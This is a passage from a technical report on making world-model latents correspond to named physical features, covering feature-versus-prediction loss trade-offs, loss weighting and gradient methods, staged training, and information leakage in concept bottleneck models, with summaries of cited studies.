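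The paper recommends the two-stage discrete encoder, but its published numbers support that choice only weakly. The one-stage continuous encoder did best on every task at every label width, though its lead was often small compared with the variation. On Lunar Lander with exact labels, it scored 93.0 ± 1.8 and the two-stage discrete encoder scored 91.5 ± 2.1. The recommendation rests on the forecasts and on how accurately each encoder recovered the state from a single observation. The paper says the two-stage discrete encoder was the most accurate at this recovery but gives no figures.

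Widening the noise on the labels from 0 to 10 per cent reduced the share of correct actions by 4 to 8 percentage points. This is surprising because zero-mean noise should mostly average out over at least 3 million recorded steps per task. The networks may have memorised some of the noise, because training went through the same labels up to 200 times.

The paper also reports that the fitted parameters came close to the true ones in CartPole and Lunar Lander. However, the Lunar Lander equations printed in the appendix have no gravity term, so they predict that a lander with its engines off will keep its velocity, and fitting the engines' power can't correct this error.

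### Anchoring a single concept

PIWM has a label for every step. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested how much a few labels can do. They trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours from their red, green and blue values, using four or five latents scaled to a total length of 1. There was no predictor. A label marked a colour as red, and the loss pulled its latents towards a fixed direction v, the first axis:

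L_anchor = 1 − z·v

The loss is zero when the latents point along v. It constrains the latents less than a calibrated coordinate would, because it fixes the direction for red but doesn't assign values to the shades between red and grey.

On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09 per cent) had a red label, yet red ended up in the intended place in all 60 runs. The percentage makes the method look less dependent on labels than it was, because the examples were repeated draws from a grid of just 512 colours. Each colour came up about 188 times, and pure red had an 8 per cent chance of being labelled each time, so it would have received about 15 labels in a run.

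*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier post from the same project, reported that anchoring red also arranged the other hues at regular intervals around a colour wheel. But another loss in that experiment pulled vivid colours into a plane, which probably explains much of the wheel.

Fraser and Wielopolski later ran a version with red as the only anchor and deleted the first latent by setting its weights to zero. The reconstruction error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.25 for cyan, the opposite colour, but not for the other colours they list. Cyan was therefore encoded at the opposite end of red's axis, although it had no label.

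The anchor may not have caused this arrangement, because an autoencoder has to keep opposite colours apart anyway to reconstruct them. Fraser and Wielopolski describe the anchor in their main experiment as rotating the colour wheel until red reaches its target. If so, the anchor mainly fixes part of the rotation that reconstruction leaves undetermined. The remaining latents can still rotate around the fixed axis.

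The first latent also encodes more than red, so deleting or editing it may affect other colours. To keep cyan out, Fraser and Wielopolski added losses that pushed all colours, labelled or not, away from the first axis, and used five latents instead of four. Deleting the first latent then raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan's unchanged. They chose that model from 60 runs for its selectivity, and the runs varied a good deal. They found no fixed loss weights that worked. The weights had to change during training, first to push colours off the axis and then to pull red onto it.

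### Equations in place of labels

PIWM uses equations for its forecasts and labels for its latents. Earlier work tried to make the equations do both jobs. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Physics Constrained Dynamics Using Autoencoders*, introduced ALPS, short for Autoencoder with Latent Physics. Its encoder estimates a state z̃ for every observation in a short recording, and a second network estimates the physical parameters from these states. A simulator then starts from the first estimated state and computes the rest of the trajectory, ẑ, using the known form of the equations. The decoder receives only the simulated states. Apart from the usual variational autoencoder term, the loss is

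Σ‖xₜ − D(ẑₜ)‖² + Σ‖z̃ₜ − ẑₜ‖²

The second sum forces the encoder's states to satisfy the equations. Without it, the encoder estimated states less accurately, because it could output arbitrary sequences after the first step. ALPS also represents an angle by its cosine and sine. On three simulated tasks and one with data from a real train, Yang and colleagues report state predictions up to 6.3 times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

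Equations for how the features change can constrain the latents considerably without any labels. In the two-feature world, knowing that each feature is multiplied by some constant at every step rules out latents that mix the features, but does not determine the latents' order or scale. Using a predictor that updates each latent separately has the same effect.

An action with a known effect can fix the scale. If the rule is s′ = 0.9s + a, a latent equal to 10s would need 10a in place of a. But if the designer must also estimate the action's strength, the scale is again undetermined.

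Even fully known equations can leave the origin undetermined. CartPole's equations don't depend on where the track begins, so every cart position could be 5 metres too large without changing the predicted motion. Shifting or rotating the whole map also leaves the equations that PIWM uses for Donkey Car unchanged. A monitor that must keep the car out of a particular lane therefore needs labels, or at least a reference point, to locate the car on the map.

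Yang and colleagues assume identifiability in a narrower sense than this report uses. They require the sequence of states and inputs to determine the physical parameters. This leaves open whether the observations and equations together determine the states.

If the designer doesn't know the equations either, a program can search for short ones. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) fits measured states with a few terms from a long list of candidates, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and sin z₁. SINDYc, the version in the PIWM comparison, also includes actions. A SINDy autoencoder learns the latents and their equations together, and penalizes the size of the coefficients to keep the equations short.

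In the two-feature world, a search for short equations would select the separate latents, because the copying model needs two terms, 0.9z₁ and 0.5z₂, while the sum-and-difference model needs four. But the variables people use don't always give the shortest equations. For the object whose speed v halves at every step, the equations for position and speed are p′ = p + v and v′ = 0.5v, which have three terms. If the first latent is instead the stopping point, q = p + 2v, the equations are q′ = q and v′ = 0.5v, which have two. The search would therefore select the stopping point over the current position.

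### A sensor present only during training

A designer may also have a privileged sensor in the laboratory, meaning one better than the finished robot will carry. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this situation with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 degrees. An ordinary colour camera can't measure the wax's temperature.

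Three Dreamer world models were trained on 180 recorded lifts. The first received and reconstructed colour images. The second received and reconstructed both colour and thermal images. The third received only colour images but had to reconstruct both, so it needed the thermal camera only in training. The thermal reconstruction loss works like a probe trained alongside the model, with a whole temperature map as its target. It doesn't assign temperature to any particular latent.

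For each model, the researchers trained a safety filter, a controller that takes over when it expects overheating, and ran it 20 times. The temperatures below convert the thermal camera's pixel values to degrees, on a linear scale from 57 to 77:

| Model receives | Model reconstructs | Pan lifted | Temperature when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 15% | 68.7 ± 6.1 |
| colour, thermal | colour, thermal | 100% | 70.9 ± 1.5 |
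| colour | colour, thermal | 100% | 67.4 ± 4.2 |

Adding thermal supervision changed the filter from usually leaving the pan on the hotplate to always lifting it, but the encoder did not learn to detect the temperature. A linear probe on the colour-only model's encoder removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 15 per cent with thermal supervision and 85 per cent with thermal images as input.

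Thermal supervision improved forecasts of whether the wax would be too hot over the next 16 steps. The F1 score was 0.90 for the colour-only model, 0.94 with thermal supervision and 0.99 with thermal input. In one recording that Kim and colleagues examined, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting it away from the heat. They suggest that thermal supervision taught the model that lifting reduces the risk, but they can't tell whether the latents or the predictor improved.

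That explains why the third filter always lifted the pan, but too early and at very different temperatures. It had learned to lift the pan in response to heat but couldn't measure the temperature. An early lift is safe, but a cook who needs the wax at 71 degrees would have to keep the thermal camera.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the colour camera couldn't show which until rice fell out. Kim and colleagues compared a model that had only the camera with one that also had a touch sensor on the gripper. They adjusted each safety threshold using 50 recorded spills, after which the arm spilled rice in 14 per cent of full-bottle trials with either model. When the bottle was empty, the camera-only controller needlessly stopped 82 per cent of pours, compared with 40 per cent for the controller with the touch sensor.

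## Trading feature consistency against prediction accuracy

In the wax experiment, training a world model to reconstruct thermal images improved its forecasts of overheating. A feature-consistency loss conflicts with the prediction loss only under certain conditions, although designers often expect it to make forecasts worse.

### When the two losses compete

Suppose an observation consists of two independent features, a named one with variance 1 and an unnamed one with variance 4. The model has a single latent, a weighted sum of the two, with the best linear decoder for the observation and the best linear readout for the named feature. Let q be the share of the latent's variance that comes from the named feature. The latent then explains a share q of the named feature's variance and a share 1 − q of the unnamed feature's, so the errors are

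reconstruction error = (1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q

feature error = 1 − q

The total loss is

(1 + 3q) + λ(1 − q) = 1 + λ + (3 − λ)q

If λ is below 3, the total is lowest at q = 0, where the latent encodes only the unnamed feature and the readout does no better than guessing the average. If λ is above 3, the total is lowest at q = 1, where the readout is perfect but the reconstruction error has risen from 1 to 4. Raising λ from 2.9 to 3.1 therefore switches the latent abruptly from one feature to the other.

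With two latents, each feature can have its own latent, and both errors are zero for any positive λ. The feature loss then doesn't reduce prediction accuracy; it only selects one of many equally accurate models, as it did in the two-feature world.

The switch happens at 3 because omitting the unnamed feature adds 4 to the reconstruction error, while omitting the named one adds only 1. The four-pixel ball is an extreme case of the same imbalance.

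The result also depends on whether the model reconstructs or predicts. Suppose the named feature has a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps and the unnamed one has 0.4. The latent can help forecast at most 0.9² = 0.81 of the named feature's variance, and 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 of the unnamed feature's. The forecast error is

5 − 0.81q − 0.64(1 − q) = 4.36 − 0.17q

The prediction loss is lowest at q = 1, even with λ = 0, so it favours the named feature without any labels. A reconstruction loss favours the unnamed feature, and so does the sum of the two losses with equal weights.

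Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, found the same pattern in a synthetic world. Two of the 102 numbers in each observation moved with the agent's actions, and the other 100 were fresh random noise. An encoder trained for reconstruction recovered the two predictable numbers only when it had almost as many latents as the observation had numbers. When they added a contrastive loss for predicting the next step, the encoder recovered both numbers at every size they tried, from 10 latents to 100. With 100 latents, it also reconstructed the observation nearly as well as it had without that loss, and its next latents were almost 50 times easier to predict.

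### Supervision that improved prediction

Adding a feature loss can also make the trained model predict better. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, reports an example from Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Each observation was a LIDAR sweep of 180 distances, one to the nearest obstacle along each ray. An autoencoder learned to compress the sweep to 8 latents and was then frozen. A recurrent network received these latents and the action, and predicted a probability distribution over the next latents and whether the game would end.

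Linear probes, trained together with the recurrent network, read the bird's vertical position, vertical velocity and rotation from the network's memory r:

L = L_next + λ Σₖ (wₖ·r − sₖ)²

L_next is low when the network assigns high probability to the actual next latents and correctly predicts the end of the game. The training data came from 10,000 games played by an expert policy with occasional random actions.

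Zahorodnii trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each value of λ. The prediction loss on both training and test data fell as λ rose, up to λ = 64. A network trained with λ = 64 predicted about as well as one twice its size trained without the feature loss. Training was also more stable. Among networks with 128 memory units, 30 per cent reached epoch 500 without diverging when λ was 64, compared with 7.5 per cent when it was zero. With 256 units, the figures were 62.5 and 10 per cent.

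The fall in training loss is the most informative of these results. The probes read from the memory but don't feed into the forecast, so networks with and without them can represent the same forecasts. If the unsupervised networks ended with a higher prediction loss, training failed to find a solution they could represent. The labels plausibly helped by directly training the memory to track velocity, which can't be read from a single sweep. Zahorodnii did not test this explanation. The high rate of divergence suggests another one, that the baseline's training was fragile and better tuning would have closed part of the gap.

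Labeling some features also affected the unlabeled ones. With λ = 64, but not with λ = 0, probes could read the unlabeled features better from the trained network's memory than from an untrained network's. When the networks forecast without new observations, the supervised ones drifted less while the bird was flying between pairs of pipes, but not while it was passing through a pair.

These results all come from one game. Because the autoencoder was frozen, the labels could change only the recurrent network, not the 8 latents. The features became easier to decode linearly from the network's memory, but none got its own coordinate, and Zahorodnii did not test whether the forecasts used them. The prediction loss is computed on latents, so it doesn't show whether decoded LIDAR forecasts improved. Freezing the autoencoder also made the comparison fairer, because every network had to predict the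 same latents and could not lower its loss by simplifying them.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, suggests when to expect such gains. Agents acted in environments with a hidden state, and some received an extra loss for predicting the true state. The extra loss made almost no difference in simple environments, where a strong learning algorithm recovered the state without it. It helped more in complex environments and with a weaker algorithm. The study tested agents rather than world models, but the pattern fits the Flappy Bird result and suggests that a model that already tracks the named features would gain little.

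### Fixed and changing weights

The simplest way to set the balance is to train several models with different fixed values of λ and compare both errors. The value of λ means little by itself because its effect depends on how the losses are scaled. For a 64-by-64 colour image, averaging the error over all 12,288 pixel values instead of summing it makes the reconstruction loss 12,288 times smaller, so the same λ gives the feature loss 12,288 times as much relative weight.

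*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on image and text classifiers, corrects for this by dividing each extra loss by its own running average and multiplying it by that of the main loss. For a world model, this gives

effective weight = λ · (average L_pred) / (average feature loss)

If the prediction loss averages 50 and the feature loss averages 0.2, then λ = 1 gives the feature loss an effective weight of 250, and each loss contributes 50. The effective weight keeps growing as the feature loss approaches zero, so training may keep correcting feature errors that are too small to matter.

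Features can also have separate weights. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) adds a linear readout with its own weight for each quantity that determines whether a robot has completed its task, and leaves LeWM's original loss unchanged. The same readout has to work on both encoded and predicted latents, so a planner that compares a predicted latent vector with the encoding of a goal image will detect differences in those quantities.

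Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several losses, have long asked whether any fixed weight is good enough. They describe the possible compromises by the Pareto front, the set of models for which no error can fall unless another rises. In the single-latent example, the front is a straight line between the two extremes. A designer might want the midpoint, with q = 0.5, a reconstruction error of 2.5 and a feature error of 0.5. No λ selects it, since every value except 3 leads to one of the extremes and λ = 3 gives every point on the line the same total loss. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) similarly proves that, for linear models with too little capacity, a weighted sum of losses can't in general reach the whole front and tends to miss the balanced compromises.

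Experiments give less reason for concern. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for well-chosen fixed weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) accepts the theoretical limit but did not find it to be a problem in practice. It also found that larger models often benefit more from joint training, as one would expect if scarce capacity causes much of the conflict. The main difficulty is finding good weights, because each candidate needs its own training run. *AutoScale* (2025) tries to find them within a single run.

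The weight λ can also change during training. Zahorodnii proposes starting with a large λ and reducing it to zero, because the labels seemed to help most early on, but did not test this. Labels would then be needed only until λ reaches zero. This should be fairly safe in a model with enough latents, because once both losses are zero, the prediction loss has no gradient to move the latents away from the named features. In the single-latent example, however, training starts to replace the named feature with the unnamed one as soon as λ drops below 3. Reducing λ to zero therefore suits a feature loss that only helps optimisation, but not one that is needed to keep a feature in the latents.

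### A tolerance instead of a weight

The designer of a safety monitor may know that an error of 10 centimetres is acceptable without knowing which λ would produce it. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, introduced a method called GECO that takes the tolerance as its input and finds the weight during training. They used it to compress images as much as possible while keeping the reconstruction error below a limit. For a named feature, the same idea becomes

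minimise L_pred, subject to: average of (z − s)² ≤ κ²

where κ is the tolerance, here 0.1 metres. Training minimises L_pred + λ · (average of (z − s)² − κ²) and updates the multiplier λ after every batch:

λ ← λ · exp(ηC)

C is a running average of the squared error minus κ², and η sets the size of the update. While the error is too large, C is positive and λ grows. Once the error is within the tolerance, C becomes negative, λ shrinks, and the prediction loss has more relative weight again.

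In the single-latent example, limiting the feature error to 0.5 selects the midpoint, which no fixed weight could do. The multiplier λ has to be 3 at that point. However, the total loss doesn't depend on q when λ is 3, so simple updates may make q and λ oscillate around their targets instead of settling.

Rezende and Viola found that autoencoders with fixed weights can also change abruptly, with groups of reconstructions suddenly merging as the weight varied. With GECO, a typical run quickly brought the reconstruction error within its limit, then improved the compression without exceeding that limit. On a set of small photographs, the divergence between the overall distribution of the latents and their target normal distribution fell from 725.2 to 45.3, with acceptable reconstructions. They did not constrain any named features, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a feature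 loss.

A tolerance can also be impossible to meet. If the camera can't determine a position to within 10 centimetres, λ will keep growing until forecast error has little effect on training. A limit on the average error can also allow large errors in some states. An encoder that is wrong by a metre in 1 per cent of states and exact in the rest has a mean squared error of 0.01, which just satisfies κ = 0.1.

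The limit can apply to the prediction loss instead. Training then minimizes the feature error while keeping the prediction loss within, say, 2 per cent of the loss of a model trained without feature supervision. This is sensible when the forecast matters most and the feature is mainly for inspection.

### Removing conflicting gradients

Another approach leaves the losses alone and changes the update that the optimiser makes. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible then raises the other. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. For a prediction gradient g_P and a feature gradient g_F with g_P·g_F < 0, the prediction gradient becomes

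g_P − (g_P·g_F / ‖g_F‖²) g_F

and the feature gradient changes in the same way. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

The prediction-loss gradient g_P = (3, 0) and the feature-loss gradient g_F = (−1, 1) conflict because their dot product is −3. Their sum is (2, 1), and a small step against it lowers the prediction loss but raises the feature loss, because (2, 1)·(−1, 1) = −1. PCGrad changes the gradients to (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (1.5, 2.5). This sum has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small enough step against it lowers both losses.

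Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is harmful mainly when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is strongly curved. A step may then lower the dominant loss less than expected from the gradients and raise the other loss more. They report success rates more than 30 percentage points higher on some multi-task reinforcement learning problems.

PCGrad can't add capacity, though. In the single-latent example, any change in q that lowers one error raises the other, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient, which here is all of it, so q stays where it started. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses, PCGrad converges either to the optimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, as they are here. They expect exact opposition to be rare in practice because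 training batches are random.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its general behaviour hard to analyse. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many such methods may work partly as regularisation, and note that most of them need a separate gradient for every loss, which takes more memory and time. A designer with only one prediction loss and one feature loss would probably do better to try a few fixed weights first.

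### Learning the features first

Staged training avoids weighting the losses against each other, because each stage has its own objective and later stages can't change what was learned earlier. The result then depends on which objective comes first. In the single-latent example, q ends at 1 if the encoder is trained first on the named feature, and at 0 if it is trained first on reconstruction.

The standard comparison of staged and joint training comes from image classifiers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict named features, which they call concepts, and then predict a label from those features alone. One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical features, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

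- *Independent* training fits the label predictor to the true features, although it will receive predicted ones in use.
- *Sequential* training first fits the feature predictor, then fits the label predictor to its outputs.
- *Joint* training fits both parts together on the label loss plus λ times the feature loss.

Joint training approaches ordinary training on the label as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. The errors are listed below, and those for the knee results are root mean squared errors on the grading scales. The ordinary network's feature predictions came from linear probes.

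| Training | Knee grade | Knee features | Bird species | Bird features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary, no feature loss | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

For knees, the sequential and joint models, which use the named features, graded slightly better than the ordinary network and needed far fewer training images to match its accuracy. For birds, sequential training raised the species error by 6.8 percentage points over the ordinary network, and joint training raised it by 2.4. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds to get the best label accuracy while keeping the features accurate.

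They also trained a network that predicts the features as a side output. It had the lowest species error, 16.2 per cent, which is another case of supervision helping a prediction. But correcting one of its predicted features doesn't change the predicted species. As in Zahorodnii's networks, where the probes are also side outputs, the features can be read but aren't used to make the prediction.

Later work still uses all three ways of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as the most faithful to human meanings but usually less accurate, because the label predictor doesn't learn to handle imperfect features. It adopts sequential training as a compromise. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports bird classification accuracies of 69.87 per cent for a standard sequential model and 70.38 per cent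 for an independent one. The method it proposes orders the features by usefulness and trains label predictors on nested subsets of them. A strictly sequential version reached 73.75 per cent with all 112 features and 72.09 per cent with only 16. Much of the accuracy lost in staged training may therefore depend on how a model selects and uses its features.

Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel that carries extra information to the label predictor, as a counterpart to residual latents. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that side channels remove the limit that the chosen concepts place on accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that the prediction then no longer depends only on concepts people understand. It proposes training the label predictor to imitate an opaque model instead, which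 makes unnamed latents unnecessary. Imitation can improve how a predictor uses the named features, but it can't supply information they lack. It would therefore not replace the residual latents of a world model, because a world model has to predict a whole observation instead of one label.

### What freezing costs a forecast

Two studies from October 2026 measured how freezing an encoder affects forecasts. Neither supervises named features, so they show the loss in prediction accuracy but not the effect on any correspondence between latent and input features.

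*Latent-Foresight* (Karypidis, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2026) compared staged and joint training on driving videos. The observations were outputs of a large frozen vision network rather than pixels, with 3,072 numbers per image patch. An autoencoder compressed these to 256 latents per patch, and a predictor forecast the latents of the next frame. The staged version trained and froze the autoencoder before training the predictor. The joint version trained both together on a reconstruction loss, a latent prediction loss and a loss on the decoded forecast.

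They scored forecasts by how well the predicted outlines of cars, pedestrians and other movable objects overlapped with the reference outlines, where 100 is perfect:

| Training | Reconstructed frame | 0.18 s ahead | 0.54 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 77.3 | 70.4 | 58.1 |
| Joint | 77.4 | 72.6 | 59.9 |

Joint training improved the forecasts by about two points without worsening reconstruction. On a second set of driving videos, it raised the share of accurate depth estimates 0.75 seconds ahead from 75.9 to 80.8 per cent. A frozen encoder's features can therefore be harder to predict even when reconstruction is just as good.

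Part of this gain may come from the loss on decoded forecasts. When Karypidis and colleagues removed that loss in tests on smaller images, the joint model's lead fell from 1.5 to 0.9 points at 0.18 seconds and from 0.8 to 0.3 points at 0.54 seconds. A staged model could also use such a loss by sending gradients through the frozen decoder to the predictor. Joint training was also less stable, and collapsed when the researchers stopped normalising the latents or let the latent prediction loss change its own target.

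Their results also qualify the advice to add more latents. Increasing the number per patch from 32 to 1,152 steadily improved reconstruction, but the forecast score at 0.54 seconds rose from 49.8 to about 54 and then fell to 52.0 at the largest size. In the single-latent example, a second latent removed the conflict because the decoder and readout were always optimal. But a real predictor has to learn to forecast every latent it receives, so extra latents that encode fine detail can make its task harder.

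The other study, by Scardecchia and Yang, kept the two stages but changed what the first one learns. They started from a pretrained image autoencoder, trained it further on videos of a robot arm, froze it, and trained a video predictor on its latents. The first stage used the loss

(1 − μ) · L_rec + μ · L_time

where L_time rewards latents that are useful for predicting what comes next and μ sets its weight. They compared several versions of L_time, training each autoencoder until it reached the same reconstruction error. The final column shows the predictor's pixel error on videos from unfamiliar robot set-ups:

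| Added loss | Autoencoder updates | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,400 | 33.9 |
| Predict next pixels | 8,900 | 34.2 |
| Identify next latents (contrastive) | 96,000 | 31.2 |
| Predict next latents | 156,500 | 29.1 |

Predicting latents reduced the forecast error by 14 per cent but took about 35 times as many updates. On familiar set-ups, it reduced the error by only 3 per cent. Predicting pixels instead, with an observation-space prediction loss, hardly helped on unfamiliar set-ups.

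Scardecchia and Yang then fixed the number of updates at 80,000 and varied μ. As μ rose from 0 to 0.7, the share of the latents' variance that a linear predictor could not forecast fell from 0.21 to 0.07, while the reconstruction error rose by 54 per cent. Making the latents more predictable therefore meant either training for longer or accepting worse reconstruction. A designer using a feature loss could easily miss a similar tradeoff by comparing only models trained to convergence, or only models trained for equally long.

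They reduced this trade-off by giving the decoder an earlier frame as a second input. This lowered reconstruction error by 17 to 25 per cent at every μ they tried. Combined with latent prediction, it reduced forecast error on unfamiliar set-ups by 24 per cent compared with ordinary training, and the new decoder alone accounted for 13 points of that. On familiar set-ups, the combination made almost no difference to pixel error. Forecasts of a robot policy's success also correlated better with real trials (0.62 instead of 0.51), though this test used only one training seed.

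The new decoder can bypass the latents by copying from the earlier frame, and it relied on that frame more heavily as μ rose. Any such bypass is a drawback for someone who wants a readable latent, because the latents can omit whatever the decoder copies, such as the position of a parked car. Keeping that position in a latent would take a feature loss, since neither reconstruction nor prediction would require it.

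## How the loss can be satisfied without the correspondence

A feature loss can make a latent encode a car's position, but a low loss only shows that the latent was close to its label on the training data. The latent may also encode other information, or the forecast may not depend on the latent. The latent may track something that was correlated with position during training, and the label itself may be wrong.

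### Extra information in a supervised latent

Suppose a scene contains only a car and a traffic light. The car's position comes in steps of 0.1 metres, and the observation records the light as 0 for red or 1 for green, which are equally common. The model has one latent, and a feature loss pulls it towards the position. The encoder can output the position minus 0.01 when the light is red and plus 0.01 when it is green, so the latent for a car at 3.2 metres is 3.19 or 3.21. The decoder rounds to the nearest 0.1 to recover the position and uses the remainder to recover the colour.

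The squared feature error is 0.0001, which corresponds to an error of one centimetre. Without this trick, the decoder's best output for the light is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss. The trick therefore lowers the total loss for any λ below 2,500. In the earlier single-latent example, the decoder could not recover both features from the latent because it was linear, but a nonlinear decoder can.

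Changing the position from 3.19 to 5.01 also turns the light green. This would affect an engineer who edits the position, but it would hardly affect a safety monitor that only reads it.

Researchers call this leakage and have measured it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and classify from those. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only images that contained neither. They froze it and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, so it also varies with the shape of other digits.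 Staged training doesn't prevent this kind of leakage, which occurred even though the first network was never trained to tell odd from even.

Leakage gets worse when the list of named features is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent features, but the researchers supervised latents for only two. They scored predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network given the true values of those two features reached 0.875, while the concept model reached 0.999. Each supervised latent also predicted the missing feature with an AUC of about 0.75.

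More recent measurements compare how much a latent reveals about the label with how much the true feature does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage of latent i as

max(0, [I(zᵢ; y) − I(sᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where y is the label, I is mutual information and H is entropy. A similar score measures extra information about the other concepts.

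They also found pairs of models with almost identical accuracy but very different leakage. Two models of simple rendered scenes predicted the concepts and the label perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model was as accurate as a classifier trained on true values, and the other was 67 percentage points worse. The second model did worse with correct inputs because its classifier relied on small variations in the predicted concepts that the true values don't have.

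Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and values above about 10 sometimes increased it again or made the label predictions worse. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 types of model. A final classifier that was too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9. A world model with a very simple predictor might have the same problem, because the encoder would have to do some of the predictor's computation.

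One remedy is to add residual latents to hold the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding a spare latent to their three-feature model. The loss does not require the spare latent to encode the missing feature, and it did not do so reliably. It predicted the missing feature with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs and sometimes encoded the two named features instead.

Another remedy is to make the supervised latent coarser. Rounding it to the nearest 0.1 metres before it reaches the decoder would erase the traffic light's colour from it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) replaced continuous scores with yes-or-no concepts on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc limit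 on information.

Rounding works less well with many latents. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the data. Rounding also discards precision when positions are continuous. Adding noise to the latent also loses precision, but it suits gradient training better because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. With noise of 5 centimetres, the decoder can't reliably detect a difference of 2 centimetres, so the encoder would need larger offsets, which the feature loss penalises more.

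### A supervised latent that the forecast ignores

Residual latents can also make the named latent irrelevant. In the three-latent model described earlier, the first latent always equals s₁, but the predictor uses a copy of s₁ in the third latent instead.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, measured this in classifiers that identify bird species from named concepts and up to 64 residual latents. They tested each trained classifier with the true concepts, with concepts from a randomly chosen other image, and with random residuals. The table shows the percentage of species it identified correctly:

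| Classifier | Normal use | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residuals | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Ordinary residuals | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Residuals with penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

With ordinary residuals, random concepts hardly reduced accuracy, so the classifier was mostly using copies of the concepts in the residuals. But the true concepts raised accuracy from 79 to 93 per cent, which on its own would have suggested that the classifier relied on them, so a designer also has to test wrong values.

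The penalty in the last row reduces the mutual information between concepts and residuals. It was the most effective of the three remedies tested, but using it assumes that concepts and residuals should be independent. In a driving scene, a car's position and the shape of its shadow are not independent, so the penalty would remove some of the information about the shadow from the residual latents.

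In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) keep the dependence between concepts and residuals and model it with a joint normal distribution. An edit to a concept therefore also shifts the residuals that usually vary with it. If a concept and a residual have a correlation of 0.8 and both have unit variance, raising the concept by 1 raises the residual by 0.8. They report effective edits and better predictions than competing methods. But an update based on correlation can be wrong. If cars in the data drive slowly when the road is wet, lowering a car's speed would also make the represented road wetter.

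A different approach trains the model with true feature values inserted. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds this loss to a classifier. For a world model, it would be

L_true = ‖D(F(z with zᵢ := sᵢ, aₜ)) − xₜ₊₁‖²

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this loss on a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 residual latents. Correcting the concepts improved the classifier's predictions only with the loss. The loss also raised the average overlap between the classifier's five most important inputs for each species and those of a classifier without residuals, from 2.01 to 4.31 out of 5.

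In another test, he wrote true concept values into chosen units of an ordinary network during training, without any loss pulling those units towards the concepts. The units still came to predict the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, so making a network use a value can help create the correspondence.

The method is less suited to a world model whose latents are already accurate. In the three-latent model, the first latent already equals s₁, so inserting the true value changes nothing, and L_true is zero even though the predictor ignores that latent. Inserting true values can help train a bird classifier because its concept predictions are often wrong, but an accurate world model has to train with values that differ from those in the current observation.

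### Training with swapped latents

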